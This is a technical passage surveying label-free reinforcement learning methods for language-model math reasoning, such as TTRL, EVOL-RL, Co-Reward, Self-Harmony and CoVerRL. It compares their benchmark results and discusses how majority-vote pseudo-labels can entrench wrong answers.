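| Instruction-tuned model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.9 / 3.3 / 3.3 | 0.8 / – / – | 22.0 / 33.6 / 32.3 | 50.7 / 62.3 / 62.9 | 24.1 / 23.5 / 28.8 | 39.5 / 10.9 / 45.3 |
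| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.9 / 16.7 / 13.3 | 2.4 / 3.3 / 3.3 | 34.3 / 44.8 / 45.8 | 63.5 / 70.9 / 73.3 | 29.6 / 28.8 / 28.8 | 53.6 / 46.0 / 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2 / 20.0 / 20.0 | 6.1 / 17.4 / 13.3 | 43.1 / 52.7 / 53.0 | 74.0 / 79.5 / 80.3 | 34.3 / 36.9 / 35.8 | 72.4 / 76.1 / 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.1 / 19.1 / 23.5 | 8.0 / 15.2 / 13.3 | 46.8 / 53.7 / 55.9 | 73.2 / 77.9 / 78.2 | 25.8 / 28.4 / 29.5 | 55.2 / 65.9 / 69.2 |
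| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.4 / 13.3 / 16.7 | 0.3 / – / – | 18.5 / 29.9 / 34.6 | 40.3 / 57.4 / 58.4 | 26.4 / 27.9 / 28.0 | 43.5 / – / 45.8 |

Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest of three baselines in 24 of 30 settings. Those 24 were 18 wins, four ties and two settings in which every method collapsed.

The differences are largest on MMLU-Pro mathematics, which has the most questions of any test (1,351). TTRL cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy there from 39.5% to 10.9%, while PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3%. In the 23 settings on other tests where both methods finished, PC-Dr.DPO led TTRL by an average of only 0.7 points. PC-Dr.DPO evidently helps mainly by collapsing less often. All scores come from the final checkpoint, not the best one.

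### Rewarding unusual reasoning: EVOL-RL

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, addressed the loss of diversity. Their method, EVOL-RL, keeps the majority vote to separate preferred rollouts from the rest, then uses embeddings of the reasoning to reward rollouts that differ from the others. The novelty of rollout *i* is

$$u_i=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar s_i+m_i\right),$$

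where *s̄*ᵢ is its average similarity to the rollouts on the same side of the vote and *m*ᵢ is its similarity to the closest rollout on either side. EVOL-RL rescales novelty to run from 0 to 1 within each side. Rollouts that match the majority receive rewards between 0.5 and 1, and the others receive between −1 and −0.5. An output without a readable answer receives −1.

In the restaurant problem, the most unusual of the five chains that end in $108 would receive a reward of 1, and the most typical would receive 0.5. A chain that ends in $96 can't receive more than −0.5, however original it is. EVOL-RL would therefore train the model against $96 even if that answer were correct.

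When all rollouts agree on the answer, TTRL makes no update, but EVOL-RL can still favour the less typical solutions. EVOL-RL also rewards uncertainty about the next token, and it raises GRPO's upper clipping limit so that rare successful outputs gain probability faster.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of questions. The table shows its AIME 2025 results in percent, with pass@1 first and pass@16 second.

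| Training questions | Untrained | TTRL | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH training set | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 17.5 / 39.9 |
| MATH-500 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 16.1 / 41.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 17.1 / 42.0 |

During training on MATH-500, the share of questions with a wrong majority answer that had at least one correct rollout changed in opposite directions under the two methods. Between steps 40 and 105, it fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. The two methods had different sets of wrong majorities by then, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits EVOL-RL's aim of keeping correct answers available in case a later vote favours them.

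The novelty reward isn't always the most important part of EVOL-RL. With MATH-500 as the training set, removing it lowered pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 41.9% to 34.8%. With AIME 2024 as the training set, removing it lowered the score by only 4.6 points, whereas removing the reward for uncertainty lowered it by 14.2. EVOL-RL's three additions also improved training with true answers, raising pass@1 on AIME 2025 by 7.1 points. Much of the method's advantage may therefore come from better exploration in general rather than special protection against wrong labels.

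### Asking the question in different words

Co-Reward, which the latest version of *Co-rewarding* calls Co-rewarding-I, takes a second vote on a reworded question. Qwen3-32B rewrites each question before training. The model in training then answers both versions, and each version's majority answer becomes the label for the other. With *a* for answers to the original, *a*′ for answers to the reworded question, and hats for the two majority answers, the rewards are

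$$r_i=\mathbb{1}(a_i=\hat a'),\qquad r'_i=\mathbb{1}(a'_i=\hat a).$$

Swapping the labels helped slightly when Qwen3-8B-Base trained on the MATH training set. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 81.2% with swapped labels, 80.2% with majority voting on both versions without the swap, and 79.8% with the original questions alone. On DAPO, training with swapped labels still collapsed. Rewording helps little once a model answers every question with the same number, because its votes on the two versions always match.

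*Co-rewarding* also introduces a more stable version, which takes its labels from a teacher. The teacher is a copy of the model that changes slowly:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta,$$

with *α* rising from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. After training on DAPO, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 91.9% on GSM8K with the teacher's labels, 75.9% with swapped labels and 64.1% with ordinary majority voting. The teacher delays the feedback from each update to the next labels. It starts as the same model, however, so it favours the same wrong answers.

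Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, had the model reword the question itself and combined the two votes differently. If an answer has vote share *p*₀ on the original question and *p*₁ on the reworded one, its score is the harmonic mean of the two shares:

$$S(a)=\frac{2p_0p_1}{p_0+p_1}=\bar p-\frac{(p_0-p_1)^2}{4\bar p},\qquad \bar p=\frac{p_0+p_1}{2}.$$

The right-hand form shows that the score is the average share minus a penalty for disagreement between the versions. Suppose a model's answers to the restaurant problem change when the reworded question lists the appetizer separately:

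| Answer | Original | Reworded | Average share | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $96 | 60% | 10% | 35% | 17% |
| $108 (correct) | 30% | 35% | 32.5% | 32% |

Pooling the votes would choose $96, but the harmonic mean chooses $108. If $96 had 45% of the votes after the rewording, its harmonic mean would be 51% and it would win under either rule.

Self-Harmony's rule assumes that the correct answer is about equally likely under both wordings and that wrong answers depend on the wording. Like TTVS's pooled vote, it can't correct errors that persist after rewording. Self-Harmony also has the model reword and solve the question in a single output, so a misreading can carry over into the new wording. Co-Reward reduces that risk by using a separate rewriter, although the same model still answers both versions.

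Self-Harmony ranked first in 28 of 30 settings, including three ties. The harmonic mean contributed less than this ranking suggests. Replacing it with majority voting lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 78.5% to 77.3% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 79.8% to 79.0% for the 8B model. Swapping labels, as Co-Reward does, gave 76.5% and 78.4%, respectively.

### More voters and a second round

RLCCF lets several models vote and gives more weight to models that agree with themselves. He and colleagues set out the rule, in which model *n* gives *K* answers and *V*ₙ(*a*) counts its votes for answer *a*:

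$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_n\Big(\max_{a'}V_n(a')\Big)\,V_n(a).$$

Suppose one model gives the wrong answer, $96, all eight times, while two others each answer $108 five times and scatter their remaining votes. A plain count favours $108 by 10 votes to 8. With RLCCF's weights, $96 wins by 64 to 50, because they give the most influence to the most consistent model, which in this case is wrong.

Asking different models can supply more independent information than rewording the question, because the models differ in training data and abilities. However, Ding and Bahuguna found that they still share some errors. Weighting by consistency could make this worse if the models are most consistent on the mistakes they share.

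Dual Consensus uses a two-stage vote. When the most common answer in the first stage is wrong, the second stage helps only if it changes which mistakes the model tends to make. Otherwise both stages will pick the same wrong answer.

### A verifier that learns from the vote: CoVerRL

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, trained one model both to solve problems and to check its solutions:

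1. Sample 32 solutions and find the majority answer.
2. Have the model check up to eight of the agreeing solutions step by step. Discard the question unless more than half of the verdicts are "correct".
3. Check a solution with the rarest answer the same number of times.
4. Have the model revise each solution that it judged wrong.
5. Reward solutions and revisions that reach the majority answer. Reward verdicts that accept the majority solutions and reject the rare one.

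The verifier's labels come from the same vote it is supposed to check, so a wrong majority can train it to judge incorrectly, as in *SPELL*. The verifier can still become useful because it learns from many questions, most of which have a correct majority answer. If it learns to recognise common mistakes from those, it can also catch them where the vote is wrong. Its judgements are therefore partly independent of the vote on any one question, but not of errors the model makes throughout the dataset.

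For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the verifier went from rejecting about 22% of incorrect solutions to rejecting nearly 50%, while rejecting only about 5% of correct ones. A filter that removed half of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones would raise label accuracy from 70% to 82%.

Pan and colleagues trained on the MATH training set. The table averages Qwen3-1.7B-Base's accuracy, in percent, on MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond:

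| Method | First attempt | After checking and revising |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| TTRL with a vote threshold of 20% | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| CoVerRL | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| CoVerRL without the filter | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| CoVerRL without training the verifier | 33.4 | 33.5 |
| CoVerRL with TTRL's clipping limit | 34.4 | 34.7 |

CoVerRL's headline gain over TTRL for this model, 5.7 points, was measured after a second attempt at answering. On the first attempt, the gain was 3.8 points, and a simple threshold of 20% achieved more than half of that. Most of the first-attempt gain also disappeared when CoVerRL used TTRL's clipping limit. TTRL collapsed with CoVerRL's higher limit, so Pan and colleagues couldn't compare the two methods fairly at that setting.

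CoVerRL did produce clearly more accurate labels as training continued. The 10% and 20% thresholds improved the labels at first, but the benefit faded as the model's answers became more uniform. By the end, label accuracy was about 70% with TTRL and 90% with CoVerRL. Pan and colleagues didn't test a threshold as strict as ScPO's, which is usually half of the votes.

The verifier can also collapse. In a related method that did not use an equal number of checks on each side, Llama-3.2-3B came to reject nearly every solution. When Pan and colleagues turned off extended reasoning, Qwen's checks became less accurate and, within 100 steps, consisted of only a verdict.

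### Answers that are easy to check

He and colleagues tested self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, it could make 94 from 4, 6 and 25 by writing 4 × 25 − 6. Finding such an expression can take many attempts, but checking one only requires calculating its value and confirming that it uses the given numbers.

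In experiments by He and colleagues, the model checked its own answers, and its judgments were used as rewards. Performance kept improving, whereas with majority voting and confidence rewards it rose and then fell. They call this preliminary evidence that such checks can avoid the limits of rewards based on agreement or confidence.

Checking whether a Countdown expression reaches its target is more independent of the original error than taking another vote, because a wrong expression misses the target however often the model repeats it. The model can still make a mistake while checking, but the arithmetic is easy, and a short program could do it without error.

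Most questions are harder to check. In the restaurant problem, the arithmetic behind $96 is correct, so redoing it wouldn't reveal the missing appetizer.
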